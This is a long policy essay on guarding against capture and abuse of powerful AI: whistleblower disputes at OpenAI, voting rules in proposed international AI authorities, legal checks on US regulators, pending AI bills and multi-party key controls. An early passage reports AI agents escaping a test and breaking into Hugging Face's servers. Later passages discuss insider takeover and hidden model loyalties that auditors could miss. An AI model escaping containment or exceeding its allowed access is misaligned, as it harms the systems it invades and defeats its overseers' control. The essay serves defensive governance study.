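Outsiders can learn of a plot only if an insider is willing to speak. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard it is to protect both secrets and dissent. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

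Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. They said Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. By their account, Wang still had access to an executive's email after a recruiting task because the IT department had failed to remove it, and she had opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

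OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR.

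Later reports gave more detail about the company's suspicions. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of passing on model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

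A company in that position had good reason to take private channels seriously. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Nobody has published the messages or the policies that applied at the time, and the researchers' letter doesn't discuss the chats with Greenblatt. An independent reviewer with the messages and policies could probably establish whether the three broke a rule, and whether OpenAI enforced the same rule against staff outside safety.

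The effect on those who stayed doesn't depend on the answer. Korbak and colleagues said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. Constantin reports that their letter cited a New York Times account in which two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

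These events show that a rule against leaks can cover a spy, a careless employee and a whistleblower alike, and that the company's own management decides which of them it has caught. They are not evidence of a plot by OpenAI's leaders. Experienced researchers dismissed from OpenAI can look for similar work at its competitors, but staff dismissed by a sole developer would have no competitor to go to. Their colleagues would know this, which could make them less willing to speak up.

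### Would a plot leak, meet resistance or provoke rivals?

A large plot to take control could stay secret for years, although people who doubt the danger often say that conspiracies leak. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated the chance of exposure in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). If each person who knows a secret has a small chance p of exposing it in a year, the chance that at least one of N people exposes it within t years is approximately 1 − e^(−pNt). Grimes took a cautious value for p of about four in a million from three conspiracies that did come to light. At that rate, a plot involving 2,500 people would have only a 5 per cent chance of exposure in five years.

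Three cases are too few to estimate p, which surely varies with the secret and the people. But for any constant p, cutting a plot from 1,000 people over ten years to ten people over one year makes exposure about a thousand times less likely, provided the chances are small. Replacing human accomplices with AI would reduce the risk of exposure in the same way. COINTELPRO involved many agents and still lasted fifteen years, so even a secret shared by many people can last long enough to do damage. Leaks are a weak defence against a small group that needs only a few months, though they remain a good one against slow abuses.

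Armed forces are a better defence at present. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI executives and inspectors have no soldiers of their own, and armies adopt new equipment slowly. Anthropic also could not alter the models it had delivered to the Pentagon, which is reassuring. But a loyalty to insiders built into a model before delivery would need no later access, and auditors who only questioned the model might well miss it. Armed forces will offer less protection as commanders hand more decisions to AI, particularly if one supplier provides all of it.

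Soldiers would be less help against an official who sought the kind of power J. Edgar Hoover had, because governments don't call out the army when a regulator's director keeps files on senators. Given the precedents, this kind of capture seems considerably more likely than a coup, and a small group could attempt it with much weaker AI than a coup would require.

Foreign governments might also intervene. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival AI project that seemed close to giving its owner dominance over them. This could deter insiders from trying to dominate the world, but it would do less to prevent a takeover at home, since governments usually deal with whoever holds power in another country. Foreign governments would also have to notice the takeover in time, and a cyberattack on the project would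 give the insiders a strong pretext for demanding emergency powers.

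## Can voting rules and legal checks prevent capture?

Voting rules and legal checks can make capture slower and easier to notice, but those in current AI proposals have gaps that a determined captor could use. Rules that prevent an authority from misusing its powers usually also make it harder for the authority to use them legitimately. Legal checks depend on judges, auditors and inspectors who can see the evidence and don't owe their jobs to the people they are checking. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court made that independence much harder to arrange.

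### The price of each extra consent

Suppose an authority has nine member governments. Each has a one in five chance of being under a captor's influence and, separately, a one in five chance of rejecting a sound measure for reasons of its own. If five governments must agree, the captor can pass a measure about 2 per cent of the time, and sound measures also fail about 2 per cent of the time. If six must agree, the figures are 0.3 per cent and 9 per cent. If all nine must agree, the captor's chance falls to about one in two million, but sound measures fail 87 per cent of the time.

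Real governments are less independent than this. Allies vote together, and one threat can move several governments at once, so the captor's true chances are higher.

The calculation also assumes that the captor wants the authority to act. A company that wants no interference, or a country hiding a data centre, needs the authority to do nothing. Under unanimity, one friendly government can block action, and the captor would have at least one 87 per cent of the time. A unanimity rule therefore protects people much better against an authority that attacks them than against one that ignores wrongdoing.

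### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this choice in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the UN with a plan for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, beginning with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch insisted that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement.

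Dean Acheson of the State Department and the public power official David Lilienthal had overseen an earlier American draft that contained no such rule. It would have spread the dangerous plants among several countries, so a government that seized the plants on its own soil would have given the others a clear warning and left them with plants of their own. Acheson thought Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly make Moscow reject it. If a great power started building bombs, the others would have to consider war whatever the voting rules were.

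The Soviet Union rejected the American plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and he refused to give up the veto. He later told the Security Council that a majority in the control body might take one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill. The Soviet Union was indeed in the minority on the twelve-member UN commission that considered the plan. On 30 December 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

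The voting rule was one of several obstacles. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he would probably have refused foreign inspectors and foreign-owned mines under any rule. The US Senate might not have ratified the treaty either. But Gromyko's objection would make sense to any government that expects to be in a permanent minority.

China could not block decisions on its own under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI. The founders would invite it to buy shares, but only 23 per cent are for sale. Even if China bought all of them, it would have about 24 per cent, including its small allotment as a country in good standing. Blocking a decision would take more than a third of the votes.

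### Counting the votes in Intelsat for AGI

Under the draft treaty that Forethought published with its plan, votes are proportional to shares. The United States holds 52 per cent, and the other eight founders together hold 15 per cent. All countries in good standing divide 10 per cent, half of it equally and half by population. Other countries and large companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, and major ones need two thirds.

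The United States could therefore pass every ordinary decision alone. The list of major decisions includes amendments to the treaty but not the appointment of the project's managers, so the United States could choose them by itself. The list also includes deciding when to deploy a model, but the draft doesn't define deployment, so the managers could argue that using a new model inside the project doesn't count.

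The other members together have 48 per cent, so no major decision could pass without the United States. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself, as a permanent member of the Security Council can.

To pass a major decision, the United States would need another 14.67 points. The other eight founders together would bring its total to 67, barely enough. If they held equal shares and one refused, the total would be about 65, which is too few. But a single rich ally that bought 15 points could also supply enough votes, and the United States would then need none of the other founders.

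These figures assume that the two-thirds threshold is measured against all shares. The draft doesn't specify this, and other readings change who is in control. If 22 or more of the other points are left out for any reason, the American 52 becomes at least two thirds of what remains.

| Shares that count towards the total | Total | US portion |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% |
| Shares with votes, if companies have bought 22 points | 78 | 66.7% |
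| Shares allotted so far, before anyone buys any of the 23 points | 77 | 67.5% |
| Shares that vote, if holders of 25 points abstain | 75 | 69.3% |

If unsold shares don't count, the United States would have a two-thirds majority on the day the project opened. It would keep that majority until other countries bought more than one point, and until then it could amend the treaty to make the advantage permanent. Abstentions could also matter, as they did when they helped the United States remove José Bustani from the chemical weapons organisation, because the special session counted only votes for and against.

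In Forethought's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founders must also agree to major decisions, which means six of the nine, however few shares they hold. This would be the only check left if the United States alone reached two thirds of the shares, but the draft treaty text omits it. The omission may be an oversight, as the draft's author calls it work in progress, but treaty drafters would need to notice it.

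Under that rule, any four founders could block a major decision. Four founders come from the chip supply chain, so the five English-speaking founders would need the support of just one of them to pass such a decision. Washington would have to pressure only one government, and the IMF's history suggests that Washington would know how to do that.

Intelsat originally used a simpler rule. Under its 1964 interim agreement, the United States had about 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. The largest member could therefore never reach the threshold alone, no matter which votes were left out of the count. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, also capped each member at 40 per cent of the votes.

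MacAskill acknowledges that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's people, but defends the 52 per cent on the grounds that the United States would probably refuse to join on worse terms. This is a reasonable argument for an American majority on ordinary business, but it doesn't require an ambiguous definition of two thirds. However, counting all 100 shares would make major decisions harder to pass. If companies bought all 23 shares on sale, Washington would need 14.67 of the 25 held by other countries, and 10 of those 25 would belong to well over a hundred governments with tiny stakes and little reason to attend.

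### What happens when nobody agrees

MIRI's draft goes to the other extreme, with a US-Chinese Council that acts only by consensus. Scher and colleagues want few parties because each additional one makes the agreement harder to change when the technology changes. Neither country could turn the authority against the other, but the two could agree to turn it against everyone else, for example by granting medical exemptions only to their own laboratories. The Council may add members later, but under consensus each new member would also get a veto.

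Deadlock can favor a country that wants weaker limits on training. If the Council can't agree, the existing limits stay in force, and an emergency change by the Director-General lapses after thirty days. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, two years of deadlock would have the same effect as raising every limit ninefold. A country that wanted weaker limits could then get them by refusing to negotiate. The drafters could reverse this by making the limits fall automatically each year unless both countries voted to keep them.

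The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how much reversing a voting rule can do, and how a powerful member can get round the new rule. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because the members had to adopt it by consensus. The WTO's founders stopped losing countries from doing this by reversing the rule, so that a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

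Appointing appeal judges still required consensus. The United States accused these judges of exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the appeal body fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case, so a losing country could stall a ruling by appealing. MIRI's Council would choose the Director-General by consensus, so either country could keep that post empty by blocking every candidate.

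### Legal limits on the regulator

Legislators can also restrain an authority by making it justify its decisions and, most simply, by giving it narrow powers. If a law lists the dangers that justify blocking a model and requires the regulator to publish its tests in advance, officials must point to a failed test to refuse approval. Nobody can list every danger in advance, so most drafters add an emergency power for unlisted ones.

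ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would subject that emergency power to prompt court review. It would also forbid the regulator to lower a safety standard once set, which would stop a captured regulator from quietly weakening the rules for its friends. But if established companies persuaded the regulator to set a needlessly expensive standard that small competitors couldn't meet, only a new law could lower it.

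Courts can protect a company only if they act before the damage is done. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Maryland could ban a film by withholding a licence, and the exhibitor had to go to court to get it shown. The justices held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, must grant the licence or go to court within a short time, and must get a prompt final decision. Lawyers still dispute how far an AI model counts as speech, but Congress could write the same three requirements into an AI law whatever the courts decide.

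Judges also need to hear from both sides. The US court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents meets in secret and traditionally heard only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it refused 11 of roughly 34,000 requests, though the government's lawyers point out that judges often made them change a request first. Judges approved every application to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, but in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. The inspector general's staff then examined 25 other files and found apparent errors in every one. They could open the FBI's files, while the judges had relied on what the FBI told them.

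An AI regulator would have as much reason as the FBI to keep its evidence secret. Congress could let lawyers with security clearances argue for a regulated company without telling their client the secret evidence, and have inspectors compare a sample of the regulator's decisions with the original test results.

An international authority would be harder to take to court, because national courts generally can't judge international organisations. In 2001 the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. He saw no evidence and had no hearing, so in 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU's measure against him. The Security Council responded by creating an ombudsperson to review such cases. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole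 sanctions committee agrees to keep it on or a member refers the case to the full Council. Kadi stayed on the list for eleven years, until October 2012. A country or company that an AI authority had wrongly cut off from chips could use a similar procedure, but it would need an answer within weeks.

Inspectors general are a weaker check when their jobs are not secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

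Fixed terms address a different danger, an official who stays too long. After J. Edgar Hoover's 48 years in charge, Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. But a president can still dismiss a director early, as Trump did with James Comey in 2017.

Expiry dates work only if renewal is difficult. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 more than 40 times. Congress eventually did better with the surveillance powers it granted after the attacks of September 2001. It extended the power to collect business records several times with few changes. When that power was due to expire again in 2015, Congress restricted it because Edward Snowden had revealed that the NSA was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The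 power lapsed in 2020.

Whistleblowers would therefore matter at the regulator as well as at the companies. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance project and later spoke to a newspaper. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year, and Drake pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence, but he had already lost his career. A law protecting staff who take classified complaints to an inspector general or a congressional committee would have to protect them during the years when an agency can punish them without a conviction.

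### Does formal independence change behaviour?

Central banks are the best place to look for evidence, because many countries have changed how independent their banks are and inflation is easy to measure. Governments are often tempted to push interest rates down before an election, which can raise inflation later. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and their economies grew no more slowly.

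Critics doubted that the laws were responsible for low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that central banks become independent where the financial industry dislikes inflation and has enough political influence to defend them, so the industry's support explains both the independence and the low inflation. Similarly, an AI authority that depends on an industry's political support is independent of the government but not of that industry.

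A 1992 study of 72 countries by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that a central bank's legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often governors lost their jobs. Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, but in March 2021 President Erdoğan dismissed the governor two days after a sharp rise in interest rates. He was the third governor to lose the job in under two years. By October 2022 official inflation was above 85 per cent.

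On balance the evidence favours formal independence, provided that politicians respect it when it becomes inconvenient. Independence would probably help an AI authority less than it helps a central bank. Anyone can check a central bank's results every month against prices in the shops, and its interest rate applies to everybody. An AI authority would make separate decisions about individual companies, and its main success would be preventing disasters, which is harder to check.

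Independence from politicians also does not protect a regulator from capture by companies. Members of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, an independent commission, served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for cause. The board still protected the established airlines for 40 years, until elected politicians intervened.

### Who can dismiss the regulators

For 90 years American lawmakers who wanted an independent regulator usually created a commission with members from both parties. The Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor* let Congress bar the president from dismissing such commissioners except for causes like neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the five-member Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause, and Slaughter sued. The ABA Journal described the dismissals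 as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president, overruling the 1935 decision. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. The majority counted issuing binding regulations, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court as executive power. An AI regulator with real authority over companies would do at least one of these and probably all three, so Congress almost certainly can't protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal.

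The majority's argument is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and a commission that nobody can dismiss may come to serve its industry, as the airline board did. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution doesn't mention dismissing officials and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, acknowledged that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without that independence. Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take those powers back.

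On the same day, the Court kept Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the protection of Fed governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses the narrower point that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts mentioned the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices that may lie outside the executive power. A new AI agency would have no comparable history to support such protection.

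Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes, so that the agency couldn't act without a member of the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. Dismissals make the problem worse. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes, and the president dismisses its two minority members and leaves their seats empty. If the law counts all five seats, the remaining three members can do nothing, which would suit a president who opposes regulation. If it counts only sitting members, the three can act without the minority party. The total against which votes are counted matters here, as it does in Intelsat for AGI.

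Another option is to separate fact-finding from punishing companies. A testing institute that only examined models and published results would not regulate anyone, so Congress might still be able to protect its director. The Court deliberately didn't define the limits of executive power, so a president could test that protection by firing the director. In 2025 Trump had already dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can only recommend changes.

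Congress could also use the Government Accountability Office, the part of the legislature that audits federal agencies. Its head serves a single 15-year term and the president can't dismiss them, but the office can only report what it finds.

### The three bills of 2026

*Slaughter* changes little for the three leading AI bills in Congress, because they would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president has always been able to fire. So the bills' protections against abuse have to come from procedure.

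The July version of the FRONTIER Act had detailed limits on emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

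The bill would also have made it harder for officials to choose a more convenient law, by barring any other federal official from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still have claimed a different reason. The Pentagon described Anthropic as a risk to military supply, and the Commerce Department's June letter relied on rules about foreign military intelligence. The bill would have sent all appeals to Washington, denying companies the choice of court that helped Anthropic in San Francisco.

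The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors licensed by the government. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the AI companies, and that the July bill dropped the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The auditors also need independence from the government, which can put pressure on them because it can withdraw their licences.

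Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses outside verifiers, but its licensing rule leaves a company in the same position as the film exhibitor in Maryland, because the regulator can block it by never answering. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would favour the company instead. A better compromise would send late decisions automatically to a judge, who could extend the delay if the government showed some evidence of danger.

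Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models themselves, both before companies use them internally and before release. The regulator could also limit the growth of capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", a phrase Hashim and colleagues quote from the bill. These are the broadest powers in the three bills, and a judge would find it hard to decide whether officials had applied such general terms fairly. The announcement of the bill's outline promised due process and a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, but did not describe a hearing, a burden of proof or a route of appeal (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

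Under the SAFE AI Act's timetable, the emergency power would start long before most other measures. If the procedures that protect companies were among the delayed measures, officials would have the strongest power in the bill for a year and a half with the fewest restraints on it. Congress could avoid this by making the right to a hearing take effect on the same day as the emergency power.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California or New York could go on enforcing its own rules if a federal regulator did too little. This would give the public some protection, but it would not help a company that the regulator punished unfairly.

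The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wants Congress to be able to override a restriction on an AI model. But the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Congress would therefore need a two-thirds vote in both houses to overturn a restriction that the president supported. If the law authorizing restrictions made each one expire within a set period, Congress would only have to refuse to renew it.

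## Can shared keys and joint approval prevent abuse?

Shared keys and joint approval can stop one corrupt official, or a few, from using a dangerous system alone. Engineers use the term multi-party authorisation for a rule that an action goes ahead only when several separate people or bodies approve it. The rule protects much less well when those people answer to the same boss, rely on the same computer screen or approve requests without reading them. Courts and auditors usually act after an official has abused a power, whereas well-designed shared controls can prevent the abuse. Armed forces and internet engineers have used such controls for decades, and several AI proposals depend on them.

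### Two people at every bomb

The US armed forces normally require at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense handbook *Nuclear Surety* calls this two-person rule the most important part of procedural security. Each person must have passed a screening programme and must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

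The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) covers less obvious gaps in two-person control. Team members must step in at once to stop a wrong or unauthorised act. They must also report any time a lone person could have tampered with a weapon, even if nobody did. Two people who both have only interim certification can't form a team, and people with access to secret information about bypassing a weapon's safeguards can't join one. During some maintenance at launch centres, two combination locks secure a door, and nobody may know both combinations.

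Launching a missile takes more people. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes the drill at Delta One, a former launch centre. Two officers took their launch keys from a box, read the coded message aloud to each other and turned their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. Together the officers cast only one "vote", and the missile needed another from outside Delta One. Wiese explains in an Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, that today's missiles also need votes from two crews, and that several crews together can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch.

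These rules protect the president's control of the weapons but don't protect anyone from the president, who alone can authorise their use under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013). The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) lists "denial of authorized use" as a danger alongside unauthorised use, and Wiese reports that the screening programme also removes people who might not turn their keys when ordered. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. An AI authority that copied only this system could stop a rogue inspector from stealing weights but would have no defence against a rogue director.

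### Codes inside the weapon

The United States began putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons mainly because it had stationed them with allies. Steven Bellovin's history of the locks, compiled at Columbia University, quotes an account of an early inspection in Europe. A German or Turkish aircraft stood ready on a runway, loaded with working nuclear weapons and with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said that if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he would shoot him, and Harold Agnew, a physicist with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

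A permissive action link is a device that prevents a weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. The earliest were three-digit combination locks. Later versions had four digits, so that two people could each know half. The newest type in Bellovin's list takes 12 digits. On recent types, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until a weapons plant rebuilds it.

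Commanders resisted the locks for a long time. They eventually accepted them because in a crisis they could spread locked weapons over many sites, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy, and still control their use. NATO added a second line of command. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), American guards handed a weapon to an allied unit only after valid orders had arrived through both the NATO and the US commands. The ally could not use the weapon without US consent, but the United States kept many other weapons that it could use on its own authority.

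A code also has to be secret. According to the same Columbia University page, the unlock code at missile silos in the United States was once eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied this.

### The key to the internet's directory

Engineers from many countries share control of a key that protects the Domain Name System, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. The top level of the directory, called the root zone, lists who runs each ending, such as .com or .uk. Digital signatures let a computer check that an answer from the directory is genuine. Signatures at each level confirm the keys of the level below, so they all depend on a single root key. A thief who stole that key could help to send people to fake sites.

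ICANN, a non-profit organisation, coordinates the system, and its IANA staff look after the root key. Verisign, an American company, maintains the root zone. Four times a year they hold a ceremony at one of two guarded sites in the United States to sign the keys that Verisign will use in the next quarter. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A month or two ahead, Verisign sends IANA a file of the keys it wants signed, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
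2. At least three of the site's seven crypto officers come to the site. They are volunteers from outside, and each has the key to a safe deposit box there that contains a smart card. ICANN and Verisign staff and external auditors attend too.
3. Staff take the signing device out of its safe. As APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains, nobody ever connects this device to a network, and it can destroy the root key if somebody tampers with it.
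4. The officers insert their cards one at a time to activate the device, and stay for as long as it is active.
5. Participants check a short fingerprint of Verisign's file to make sure that nobody has altered it, and the device signs the keys.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the PIN for every card to be 11223344. IANA can publish the PIN because the protection comes from the cards and the people in the room.

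IANA also publishes nearly everything else. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 63* documents the ceremony of 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia. Anyone could watch it live, and can now download the footage from three audit cameras, the script with handwritten notes, the logs of the signing computer and the device, and the software that the computer ran.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 crypto officers, who come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Iceland. Nobody closely tied to ICANN or Verisign may serve. Seven other people, from six countries including China and the United States, hold shares of a separate key that unlocks the encrypted backups. Any five of them together can use that key, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

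Staff can bypass the officers in an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows them to drill open the safe deposit boxes if too few officers can attend, as long as they film it. In April 2020, during the pandemic, officers posted their keys to California in advance and watched the ceremony by video. A dishonest operator could therefore activate the device without the officers, whose main power is to make a secret ceremony very difficult.

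*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an earlier design from 2008, would have gone further by splitting the root key among several organisations, so that no single operator held all of it.

Publicity protects the root key of the internet's directory from misuse because a forged signature is useful only if it reaches other people's computers, where engineers may spot it. Someone secretly running a stolen AI model on their own chips would send nothing to anyone, so an AI authority would need stronger safeguards than the directory does.

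### Splitting a secret so that part of it is useless

A threshold scheme splits a key among n holders so that any k of them can use it and fewer than k cannot. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published one in 1979 in *How to Share a Secret*. This is better than giving two people half a code each, because someone who knows half of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try instead of 10,000.

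Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. Take a secret, 11, that any three holders should be able to recover. The person who splits it picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 2, and forms the curve f(x) = 11 + 5x + 2x². All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Each holder gets the height of the curve at one point:

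- f(1) = 18, which leaves 1
- f(2) = 29, which leaves 12
- f(3) = 44, which leaves 10
- f(4) = 63, which leaves 12
- f(5) = 86, which leaves 1

The secret is the height of the curve at zero. To find it, the holders multiply each share by a number that depends only on who is taking part, and add the results. For the holder at point 1, working with those at 2 and 3, the multiplier is (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 3. The same formula gives −3 for the holder at 2 and 1 for the holder at 3. The sum is 3·1 − 3·12 + 10 = −23, and adding 34, which is twice 17, gives 11. Any other three holders would get the same answer. For example, holders 3, 4 and 5 have the multipliers 10, −15 and 6, so their sum is 100 − 180 + 6 = −74, and adding 85, which is five times 17, gives 11.

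Holders 1 and 2 cannot learn anything about the secret by combining only their two shares. They can work out that it equals 3·1 − 3·12 plus the third share, which modulo 17 is the third share plus one. But the third share could be any of 17 numbers, so the secret could be too. A faster computer would not help, because their shares do not contain the missing information.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

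Shamir's method protects a key only while it is in pieces. When three holders combine their shares on a computer, that computer has the whole key, and whoever controls it can keep a copy and use it later without the other holders. The person who made and split the key also had a copy.

Threshold signing avoids rebuilding the key. Suppose that a group signs a message by turning it into a number, raising that number to the power of the secret, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 103. If the message becomes 64, the signature is 64^11, which leaves 14. Instead of revealing their shares, the holders at points 1, 2 and 3 each raise 64 to the power of their own share, and get 64, 72 and 100. Anyone can then combine the three results by using the multipliers 3, −3 and 1 as powers:

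64³ × 72⁻³ × 100 = 14 (modulo 103)

Here 72⁻³ is 30, because 30 × 72³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 103. The answer is the correct signature because multiplying powers adds their exponents, and the powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps modulo 103. Nobody worked out the secret, 11, during the calculation. With numbers this small, a thief could find it by trying every power, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

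The holders can also create the key themselves, so that no one ever sees all of it. Each holder chooses a random number and splits it among the group, then adds up the pieces they receive. Each sum is that holder's share of the key.

### Why independent holders matter more than many holders

Suppose nine people or governments hold shares of a key, and any six of them together can use it. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that exactly six are corrupt is 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³, where 84 is the number of ways to choose six holders from nine. Including the cases with seven, eight or nine corrupt holders, the total is about 0.00006. Four corrupt holders can't use the key themselves, but they can block its use by refusing to take part, because only five holders remain. The chance that at least four are corrupt is about 0.008.

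| Holders needed, out of nine | Chance that corrupt holders can act alone | Chance that corrupt holders can block action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | One in a billion |
| 3 | 5% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 61% |

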